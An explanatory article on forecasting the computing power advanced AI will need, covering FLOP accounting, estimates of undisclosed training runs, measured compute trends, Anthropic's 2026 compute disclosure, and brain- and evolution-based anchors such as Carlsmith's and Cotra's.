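# Forecasting how much computing power advanced AI will need

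## What a compute forecast predicts

A compute forecast estimates how much computing power artificial intelligence will need, or will use, by some future date. Chipmakers and power companies want these forecasts because they have to build years ahead. Researchers who study when very capable AI might arrive want them because compute comes in standard units, while data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, do not, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Estimates of how much compute a generally intelligent machine would need differ by factors of millions or more, partly from ignorance and partly because people use the same word for several different quantities, a confusion that often starts with the units.

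### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Forecasters measure computational work in FLOPs and the speed of a chip or data center in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters usually compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

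Getting from speed to work takes a number of chips, a length of time and a utilization rate, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. (Chips spend much of their time waiting for data.) Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, puts Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, at 10^15 FLOP/s and assumes 40% utilization. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 such chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

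```
100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 8,640,000 s ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP
```

That is a realistic size. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for a closely related chip. At that price, the run above, which uses 240 million chip-hours, would cost $360 million to $720 million. The utilization figure is uncertain. The same paper uses 15% to 35% for most training, and at 20% the same chips would do half as much computation in the hundred days.

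A chip's speed also depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Dean's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is for an H100 using 16-bit numbers. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the same chip reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is the specification that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses. A FLOP/s figure that leaves out the number format can therefore mislead by a factor of two.

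Real fleets mix chips of several makes, so forecasters often count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method works better for training than for running models, where a chip's memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in that year, so a count of H100-equivalents would have badly understated the growth in how many AI agents the chips could run.

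### What developers spend compute on

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, the model predicts each next piece, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The average error is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the model's size, data and compute. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce one finished model, including both stages.

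Inference is running the finished model. A typical model uses one or two FLOP per parameter for each piece of text it processes, so inference compute grows with the number of users and with how long the model reasons before it answers.

Developers also need experiment compute to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this takes both researchers to come up with ideas worth running and compute to test them. Experiment compute includes trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released.

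Experiments use a large share of AI developers' compute. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of its released models took 9.6% of that. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher because experiments tend to keep chips less busy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and an estimated third or less on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A forecaster who extrapolates only the famous training runs therefore leaves out most of the compute these companies buy.

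### Requirement, demand and supply

The compute requirement is the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability with a given set of algorithms. It does not depend on the price of chips. Compute demand is the computing power that developers and users want to buy at a given price. Supply is the amount of computing hardware that the industry can build and provide with electricity.

A 2022 estimate shows how far apart the first two can be. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak asked what it would cost to run a model big enough to do a remote worker's job. His rough answer for a model with 10 trillion parameters was $100 to $1,000 an hour. He thought a system costing $1,000 an hour was unlikely to replace workers at scale. At that price, a developer could meet the requirement and find almost no demand.

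A training requirement is a total, in FLOP, while the supply of computing power is a rate, in FLOP/s, so comparing them requires assumptions about how long the training run will last and what share of the world's chips the developer can use. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) that OpenAI was using only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Comparing the requirement for one training run with the supply from every AI chip in the world therefore overstates the computing power available to such a company roughly tenfold. A developer's share can grow, and it would have to if training compute keeps rising fivefold a year while the computing power of new chips rises 2.5-fold, the current rates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

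Demand for computing power has so far risen even as the amount needed for a given result has fallen. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains little of this, since the performance a dollar buys in chips grows only about 49% a year. Much of the rest presumably comes from models that need fewer FLOP for the same answer. Over the same years, Anthropic's compute spending rose more than ninetyfold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You (2026) in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

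If each task takes a tenth of the compute and users ask for thirty times as many tasks, total compute triples. Economists call this general pattern the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that Britain burned more coal even as better steam engines needed less of it for each job.

Anthropic's case does not isolate the effect of cheaper AI, though. Its models also got much better, and customers moved to the new ones even though they could have bought the old level of ability for less. Much of the spending was on research, which reflects what the company and its investors expect to sell later. Anthropic was also overtaking a rival, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105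 billion in August. The case is still enough to show that more efficient AI does not necessarily mean fewer chips.

### Why nobody knows the requirement

Nobody has built the AI whose computing needs are being forecast, so nobody can measure those needs directly. People also disagree about what that AI would be. Barak found people using "artificial general intelligence" for anything from a program that aces IQ tests, to one that could work as an above-average employee in many industries, to the mass replacement of human jobs, to conscious or superhuman machines.

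These bars can be orders of magnitude apart in compute. Beating the world chess champion took far less than the general intelligence early AI researchers assumed it would require. Similarly, passing a test can take far less than doing a job. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time does well on an exam, but it completes a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20) if any error makes the task fail. Barak expects the resources needed to grow by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If so, the last few percentage points of reliability could take more resources than all the earlier ones.

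Three definitions do most of the work in compute forecasts:

- Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra used this target in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", probably the best-known compute forecast. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defended it as a way to isolate what people care about, while accepting that it leaves open what the program looks like. For the calculation itself she narrowed it to one trained model that would have such an effect once many copies were running.
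- AI that can do all remote work has to match people at any job they can do through a computer. This avoids robotics, and it is easier to picture than an industrial revolution. It is a demanding bar all the same, because the least automatable remote job sets it.
- AI that automates AI research needs to do only one kind of work, and companies have begun to track it: Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of AI research that AI performs. A broader relative, from Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, is AI that automates everything people do to advance science and technology.

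The research bar may be the lowest of the three, and clearing it could make the other two easier to clear, since automated researchers would presumably look for ways to do more with less compute. Some forecasters prefer a bar they can measure now, such as a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Someone still has to judge how long a time horizon AI would need to transform an economy.

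Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report suggests that she would probably have used the same anchors under somewhat different definitions of transformative AI. An anchor is a quantity from nature, such as the computation done by a brain, that stands in for the unknown requirement. If the guide is right, the exact definition hardly affected her numbers, but this also means that her method cannot distinguish the compute needed to meet one definition from the compute needed to meet another. Her estimates vary far more between anchors than between definitions, with central estimates ranging from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP depending on the anchor.

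The compute needed to reach even a precisely defined target depends on the algorithms used. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so a target that requires 10^30 FLOP with one year's methods might require 10^28 with methods developed a few years later. Cotra therefore estimated how much compute training would take with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, then adjusted for later improvements.

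The convention makes estimates comparable, but perhaps no amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 algorithms. If they lacked some necessary ingredient, the 2020 requirement is infinite, and dividing it by later gains gives nothing useful. Cotra reserved 10% of her probability for the possibility that all her anchors were much too low. Whether 10% is enough depends on how much one thinks is still missing, and much of the disagreement over her report is about this.

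### The calculation

With a target and a base year fixed, the forecast has two parts. The first asks when a developer could train the system:

```
FLOP needed in year t = requirement in the base year ÷ algorithmic gain since then

training is feasible once: FLOP available for one run in year t ≥ FLOP needed in year t
```

Many forecasters make the same comparison using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain. They estimate when effective compute will exceed the original requirement. To estimate the compute available, Cotra combined the falling price of computation with a guess at how much a developer would be willing to spend.

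If a hypothetical training run required 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and algorithms have since become 1,000 times as efficient, the run now requires 10^27 FLOP. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example deliver 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, so the developer needs either about three times as many chips or most of a year with the same chips.

The second part asks how much compute the developer will want altogether:

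```
total demand = training + experiments + inference
```

If the final training runs use a tenth of research compute, as they roughly did at OpenAI in 2024, a run of 10^27 FLOP implies about 10^28 FLOP for all research. If serving customers takes a third of the company's total compute, that total is 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, fifteen times the run itself. Doing that much computation in a year would take about 1.2 million H100s at 40% utilization. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

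The ratios in this example come from two companies' spending and could change. The inference term depends least on the others, because the training requirement does not determine how many people will use a model or how long it will run for each of them. Supply also affects all three terms, because a chip shortage raises prices, which reduces demand.

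## Measuring the compute that AI uses now

The calculation requires a figure for how much compute developers use today. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on one of the few exceptions. Forecasters therefore have to rely on outside estimates, some of which have turned out to be several times too high.

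### Estimating an undisclosed training run

When outsiders know a model's size and how much text the developer trained it on, they can use a standard approximation:

```
training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
```

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word. To predict one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP per parameter.

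Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), to check the formula. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

```
6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP
```

Meta's own figure is the same. The main alternative method is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the speed of each chip and the utilization, as in the earlier example of 100,000 chips. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for this model. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which overestimates Meta's figure by about 17%.

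This is about as good as the hardware method gets, because Meta disclosed the chip-hours. For a secret run, an outsider has to guess how many chips the developer used, for how long, and at what utilization. Across the 15% to 35% utilization range that Denain and Wu use, the same chip-hours give estimates from 1.7 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider also can't tell from a news story about a huge new data center how much of it went to one model.

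The formula is also hard to apply to closed models. Many of them use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a fraction of the parameters for each token. The formula needs the number of active parameters, and using the total instead can overestimate compute several times over. The formula also fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model has to generate many attempts before it learns from any of them, and developers rarely say how many. Reinforcement learning used to add little to the total. But Epoch AI noted in a joint post with writers from Google DeepMind that in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, it already took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

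If a model's size, training text and chips are all secret, a forecaster can estimate its compute from test scores. The forecaster plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would explain the new model's score. This assumes that the new model turns compute into ability about as well as the old ones did. That assumption fits OpenAI's o1 poorly. The model probably started from GPT-4o and added less than 10% to the pretraining compute, but accuracy on a set of hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%. The joint post attributes this to reasoning training yielding far more per FLOP than further pretraining would have.

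In a similar case from Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that Anthropic had scaled up pretraining between these models.

Prices also provide weak evidence about compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd took the roughly fivefold higher price of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, as some evidence that it was about five times as large. But a price includes a profit margin, which can change. Even if the size estimate is right, training compute could have grown fivefold if Anthropic used the same amount of text, or twenty-five-fold if it increased the text in proportion to the model's size.

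A training budget is better evidence of a model's training compute than a customer price, but it still leaves a wide range. In a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. If the cost was $20 million to $50 million and the model was trained on H100s, Denain and Wu's ranges for chip prices and utilization imply that training took roughly 4 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the model was below 10^26 FLOP, but the high end of the range is more than ten times the low end.

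### The measured trend

Epoch AI maintains a public database of more than 3,700 models going back to 1950, described on its *AI scaling* page. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Among the top five models, the trend has risen by a factor of about 10,000 in all. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán in 2024, put the growth in frontier models' training compute at four to five times a year. The difference gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on the data and the choice of models.

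The measured growth rate also depends on which models are chosen as endpoints. Grok 4's training run is among the largest in the data, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,600 times the 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI reported for GPT-3 in 2020. A line between those two models rises only 4.2-fold a year, because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time.

Forecasters have been fitting lines like this since 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) studied 123 milestone systems. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with the improvement of computer chips, and grew much faster afterwards.

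| Measurement | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | Largest training runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 2010–2022 | about 6 months | 4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large systems only | 2015–2022 | about 10 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

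The two rows from Sevilla and colleagues come from the same dataset. In late 2015 a few companies began training systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and Sevilla and colleagues gave these systems a separate trend line, which started higher and rose more slowly. A forecaster can therefore get growth of 4× or 2.3× a year from the same estimates, depending on which models they include.

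The growth rate reported in 2018 did not last. The largest system in that analysis was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017 that took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP by OpenAI's estimate. If the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months, they would have reached about 3 × 10^31 FLOP by the time xAI released Grok 4, more than 50,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. Amodei and Hernandez did not say the growth would go on for that long. Whether the current rate can continue depends on chips, power and money.

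### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. He also argued that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress.

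His figure includes reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified this, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The figure is therefore roughly comparable with Epoch AI's estimates, which means that some of the year's leading models took less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, which xAI had released the year before.

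Anthropic was arguing for a lower regulatory threshold at the time. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. But he expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the company had no obvious reason to understate its compute.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about the size of frontier models, had a higher figure for at least some of the models in question. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. In his reply to backslashN, he accepted that some Opus models were probably below 10^26 and worked out what he might have got wrong. His old and new guesses can both go through the standard formula:

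```
old: 6 × 650 billion active parameters × 78 trillion tokens ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
new: 6 × 450 billion active parameters × 27 trillion tokens ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP
```

The token counts follow from Nesov's assumption of 120 tokens per active parameter in the old guess and 60 in the new one. The model shrinks by less than a third and the ratio halves, but the compute falls fourfold because a smaller model also gets less text at any given ratio. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices, its profit margins and a guess at how efficiently its chips ran. He now thinks the chips ran less efficiently, so a smaller model can explain the same prices.

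Nesov also suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic rather than 8-bit. His new guess is a quarter of the old one in FLOP, but an H100 does about half as many 16-bit operations per second, so the number of chips needed only halves, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He is unsure which kind of FLOP Anthropic was counting.

For the very largest models, Nesov's estimates are compatible with the disclosure. McCandlish's statement covered "most" of the year's Claude models, so Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more. Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as an illustrative figure for Fable 5.0. He expects a bigger model in 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, where he had previously expected 6 × 10^27 in 8-bit. This revision hardly changes how much hardware he expects Anthropic to use. By his account, Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast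 as 16-bit, so switching to 16-bit on the same chips for the same time would account for nearly all of the fourfold reduction.

For the Opus 4 series, the estimates conflicted, and the outside estimate was too high. Estimates for other companies may not be too high by the same factor. McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If he is right, some of the overestimation came from treating Anthropic as a typical developer, and the figure for Grok 4 could still be about right.

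### What an error in the baseline does

Suppose that the oldest estimate in a series is correct and the newest is five times too high. A line through the two exaggerates the growth, and the exaggeration is worst over short periods:

```
true growth per year = fitted growth per year ÷ 5^(1/years)

fitted over 2 years: 5× a year is really 2.2×
fitted over 3 years: 5× a year is really 2.9×
fitted over 5 years: 5× a year is really 3.6×
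```

If all the estimates were five times too high, the growth rate would still be correct. But the errors are probably concentrated in the estimates for recent models, which could distort the growth rate. OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute and Meta published Llama 3.1's, while many of the newest models have only outside estimates. Fitting a line through many models reduces the effect of a mistake about one of them, but it doesn't help much if the recent estimates share the same mistake.

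Errors in estimates of current compute can change a forecast substantially. A forecaster might think that a future system requires 10^29 FLOP, that today's largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that compute grew 5× a year over the three years up to that run. At that rate, developers reach 10^29 FLOP in 3.3 years. If the largest run really used 10^26 FLOP, the correct growth rate is 2.9× a year and the wait is 6.4 years.

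That example assumes that the requirement was estimated independently of current models, for instance from the computation in a brain. If a forecaster instead expects the system to need 200 times as much compute as today's best model, a fivefold underestimate of the baseline also lowers the requirement fivefold, which partly offsets the error. The growth rate is still wrong, and the wait becomes 4.9 years.

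If Epoch AI's 2020 figures are right and all its latest ones are five times too high, training compute has grown about 3.8× a year since 2020. This case is pessimistic because the disclosure concerns only one company, which may be unusually efficient. If Claude models drop out of the top five by compute, the trend for the largest training runs might barely change. But it becomes much harder to assume that the most capable model in a given year also used the most training compute.

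### What the usual count leaves out

Epoch AI counts the compute used for pretraining and the training that follows, but excludes supporting work such as generating synthetic data. This keeps the estimates manageable, although some of the excluded work contributes directly to what a model can do.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", is probably the clearest example. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A developer starting from nothing would still have to train the teacher, so measuring only the student's run would make it seem that the compute needed for this level of performance had fallen more than thirtyfold. Meta made its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models in a similar way, from a larger one called Behemoth. It is hard to decide how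 to count the teacher's compute, because one teacher can train many students, and adding the full amount to each student's total would count the same FLOP repeatedly.

Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from Mythos. If it did, and if Anthropic counted only Opus 4.8's own training run, the figure Anthropic disclosed would understate the compute it took to produce the model.

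Synthetic data raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Microsoft trained phi-4 on a great deal of text generated by GPT-4o, and generating that text took the equivalent of about 25% of phi-4's pretraining compute. Epoch AI and its co-authors call this a relatively extreme case. The European Union's AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in training compute, while the Biden administration's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not.

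Developers also train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Training them can involve generating millions of sample answers. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules. Such work can use substantial compute, but outsiders have little information for estimating how much.

The compute used for experiments is even further removed from the finished model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how many FLOP it took to develop each one. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. None of this compute is counted in the training compute of the models that benefited, and much of it was used at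 other organizations.

These omissions mostly don't matter for forecasting when a developer could train a particular system, as long as the estimates of required and available compute leave out the same things. A forecast of total demand has to include what they leave out.

### How developers divide their compute

Spending data give a rough check on how much compute goes to things other than the famous training runs. Denain and Wu's ranges imply that a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s costs between $120 million and $560 million. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost $10 billion, according to You, so one such run would have taken between 1% and 6% of that quarter's spending. A company with modest training runs can therefore still have an enormous compute bill, if it also uses its chips for a lot of other work.

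OpenAI's capacity supports the same conclusion. At 40% utilization, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents it was using at the end of 2025 would have needed a little over eight days to do as much computation as Grok 4's training took. A real run would take longer, since a developer cannot easily use all its chips for one model. Epoch AI counts the compute that each developer uses rather than what it owns, because some rent most of their capacity from cloud companies.

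Published breakdowns of compute spending are still incomplete. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on inference in 2024, on top of its $5 billion for research and development. If final training runs took 9.6% of the research and development spending, as Denain and Wu estimate, they made up about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending.

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing estimates of how it uses its research and development compute. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of this compute during the week of July 13 to 20, and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If research took at least two thirds of Anthropic's total compute, as Downing's estimate for the first half of the year implies, safety work used 4% to 6% of the total and AI-driven research used 8% to 12%.

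Some of the 12% presumably went to running finished models as research agents. This is technically inference, but the amount depends on the company's research plans rather than on how many people use Claude. As AI does more of the research, a forecast based on customer numbers will miss more of the demand for inference.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose to publish its compute allocation partly because compute is among the easiest research inputs to verify. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. For now, the figures cover a single week, and neither percentage separates final training runs from experiments. Forecasters most need that division to estimate a developer's total demand from one model's training compute.

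## Estimating the requirement from brains and evolution

The size of today's training runs gives forecasters a starting point, but they must separately estimate how much more compute advanced AI will need. For a long time the human brain was the only working example of general intelligence, so forecasters usually based their estimates on it. In this approach, a forecaster first estimates how fast a brain computes, in FLOP/s, and then how much computation it would take to train a machine with similar abilities, in FLOP. The first estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude and the second by many more.

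### The speed of a brain

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, got around this by looking at a part of the nervous system whose job computers could already do. The retina, a layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion in about a million patches of an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

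```
retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second
brain:  10^9 × 100,000 (brain size ÷ retina size) = 10^14 instructions per second
```

An instruction isn't quite a FLOP, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties. Moravec pointed out that his estimate is probably too low for simulating actual neurons, since it allows each one only about 1,000 instructions a second. He was estimating what an efficient program would need to do the same job as large groups of neurons.

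Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his estimate of the requirement rose a hundredfold. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

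The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. In a 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he used 10^16 for reproducing what each region of the brain does, and 10^19 for also simulating the important details of every neuron and connection.

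The level of detail matters even more in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of what it would take to copy a particular person's brain in software. They listed eleven levels. A model that treats neurons as simple spiking units needs about 10^18 FLOP/s, one that includes the electrical state of each part of each neuron needs 10^22, and one that adds the chemistry inside the cells needs 10^25. Simulating individual molecules would take 10^43. In an informal poll at their workshop, most participants expected the necessary level to lie between the spiking model and the chemical one, a range that still spans a factor of ten million. But copying a brain is more demanding than matching its abilities, so these figures are probably too high for a forecast of AI.

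### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do any cognitive task a brain can. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares the problem to estimating how many bricks it takes to build a bridge by studying the only bridge in town. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

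The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up the signaling between brain cells. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical spike across its connections, called synapses, to other neurons. He assumes that a model has to reproduce the signals and can leave out most of what goes on inside the cells:

```
synapses:  10^14 to 10^15 × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s
neurons:   10^11 × 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each                       = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s
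```

Much of the difference from earlier estimates of this kind comes from the firing rate, because many of them assumed that neurons fire more often. The top of the range for neurons allows for a level of detail that Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists would consider unnecessary. He also has to account for learning and other kinds of signaling, such as chemicals that spread through the brain. Many of these processes are slower or less precise than spikes, so he thinks they probably add little to the total even if they matter to how the brain works.

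This estimate could be too low or too high. One research group trained a large artificial network to imitate a single neuron, and using a model that large for every neuron could bring the total to about 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and duplicate one another's work, so modeling each one may take more computation than necessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

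He used three other methods, mostly as checks:

- Scaling up from a part of the brain, as Moravec did. Recent neural network models of the retina imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. An image classifier running ten times a second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith's middle guesses about how much of the brain does a similar job, and how much better it does it, imply 10^15 to 10^16. He calls the numbers behind those guesses "very made-up".
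- Physical limits on energy use. An ordinary computer erases information as it works, and physics sets a minimum energy cost for doing so. On the brain's 20 watts, an ideal computer could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This isn't a strict upper limit on the requirement, because the brain may use operations that don't resemble FLOPs.
- Communication. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how fast signals travel across the brain's connections and compared this with supercomputers, which gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't vet this estimate.

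Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the task, and gives less than a 10% chance that it requires more than 10^21. A single H100 is rated at 10^15. He warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned toward lower figures. They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Some assumed that simple models of neurons are adequate until someone shows otherwise, while others wanted evidence that the biological detail could be left out. Neuroscience could not settle this when he wrote. Researchers had mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986, but they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

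### From brain speed to training compute

Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to run a brain-like system, but training one takes far more. He gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Nobody knows the ratio for a brain-sized model, so forecasters can't calculate its training requirement from Carlsmith's estimate alone.

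Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's brain speed to estimate this second quantity, and came up with six answers for a transformative model trained with 2020 algorithms. Each is a wide probability distribution, and her weights express how likely she thought each one was to describe the minimum requirement:

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median, FLOP | Weight |
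|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain growing up, with a large penalty for machines | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized model, learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
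| Neural network, long horizon | The same model, learning from months or years at a time | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

Summaries of the report don't always match it. For example, Epoch AI's guide lists the long-horizon anchor at 10^37 FLOP with a weight of 20%, and the short-horizon anchor at 10^32 FLOP with a weight of 15%.

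### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Cotra supposes that a person takes about 32 years, or a billion seconds, to reach peak productivity:

```
10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP
```

Cotra didn't think 10^24 FLOP would be enough, and raised the median a thousandfold to 10^27, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary. Existing models needed much more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which a model has to acquire. Cotra also thought training was more like manufacturing a brain than running one, and an informal comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts had found that the human versions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture.

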